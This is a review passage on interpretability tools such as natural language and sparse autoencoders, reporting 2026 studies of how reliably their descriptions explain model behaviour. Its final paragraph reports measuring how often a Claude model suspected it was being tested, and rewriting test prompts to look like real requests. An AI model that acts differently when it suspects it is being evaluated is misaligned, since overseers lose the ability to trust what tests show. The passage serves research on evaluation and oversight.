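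Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by adding a final stage of training in which a language model rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague. They also found that longer training could make the descriptions less useful, for example by making them worse at revealing when a text was written, even as they became better for reconstructing activations. An analyst who chose a version by variance explained alone could therefore choose a less informative one.

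Descriptions that name the right concept may still not explain the behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?*, using unexpected behaviour found in ordinary conversations. In one case, a short piece of code defined randomNum(max, min), and Google's Gemma 3 gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 when the parameters were renamed a and b, so the original names had caused the error.

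In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then predicted whether the change would alter a given behaviour. It did no better with access to a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or a model trained to answer questions about activations. The same was true of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the thing being changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. When a change did alter the behaviour, a natural language description stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

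The result shows that a fluent description of what a model represents can't replace an experiment. It doesn't contradict the successful investigations, because those required agents to name a hidden concept, while this test required them to predict the effect of a change. The test also barred the predictor from intervening in the model, the method Lindsey and colleagues used to confirm the Texas step.

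Language models can run many of the experiments too. Karvonen and colleagues had an AI investigator propose explanations and test each with 5 to 15 changes to the prompt, for about $1 to $2 per investigation. Rerunning the model shows the effect of each change, so the result doesn't depend on the investigator's opinion. A person can check a claim like the one about parameter names without reading any activations.

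Claims about what a model represents but leaves out of its output are harder to check, because nobody can observe the right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their descriptions to measure how often Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. They then rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more like real requests, which should have made the model less suspicious. The measured suspicion fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several differences were small enough to be noise. This result supports using the measure to compare two versions of a test, but it doesn't show how suspicious the model was in either.
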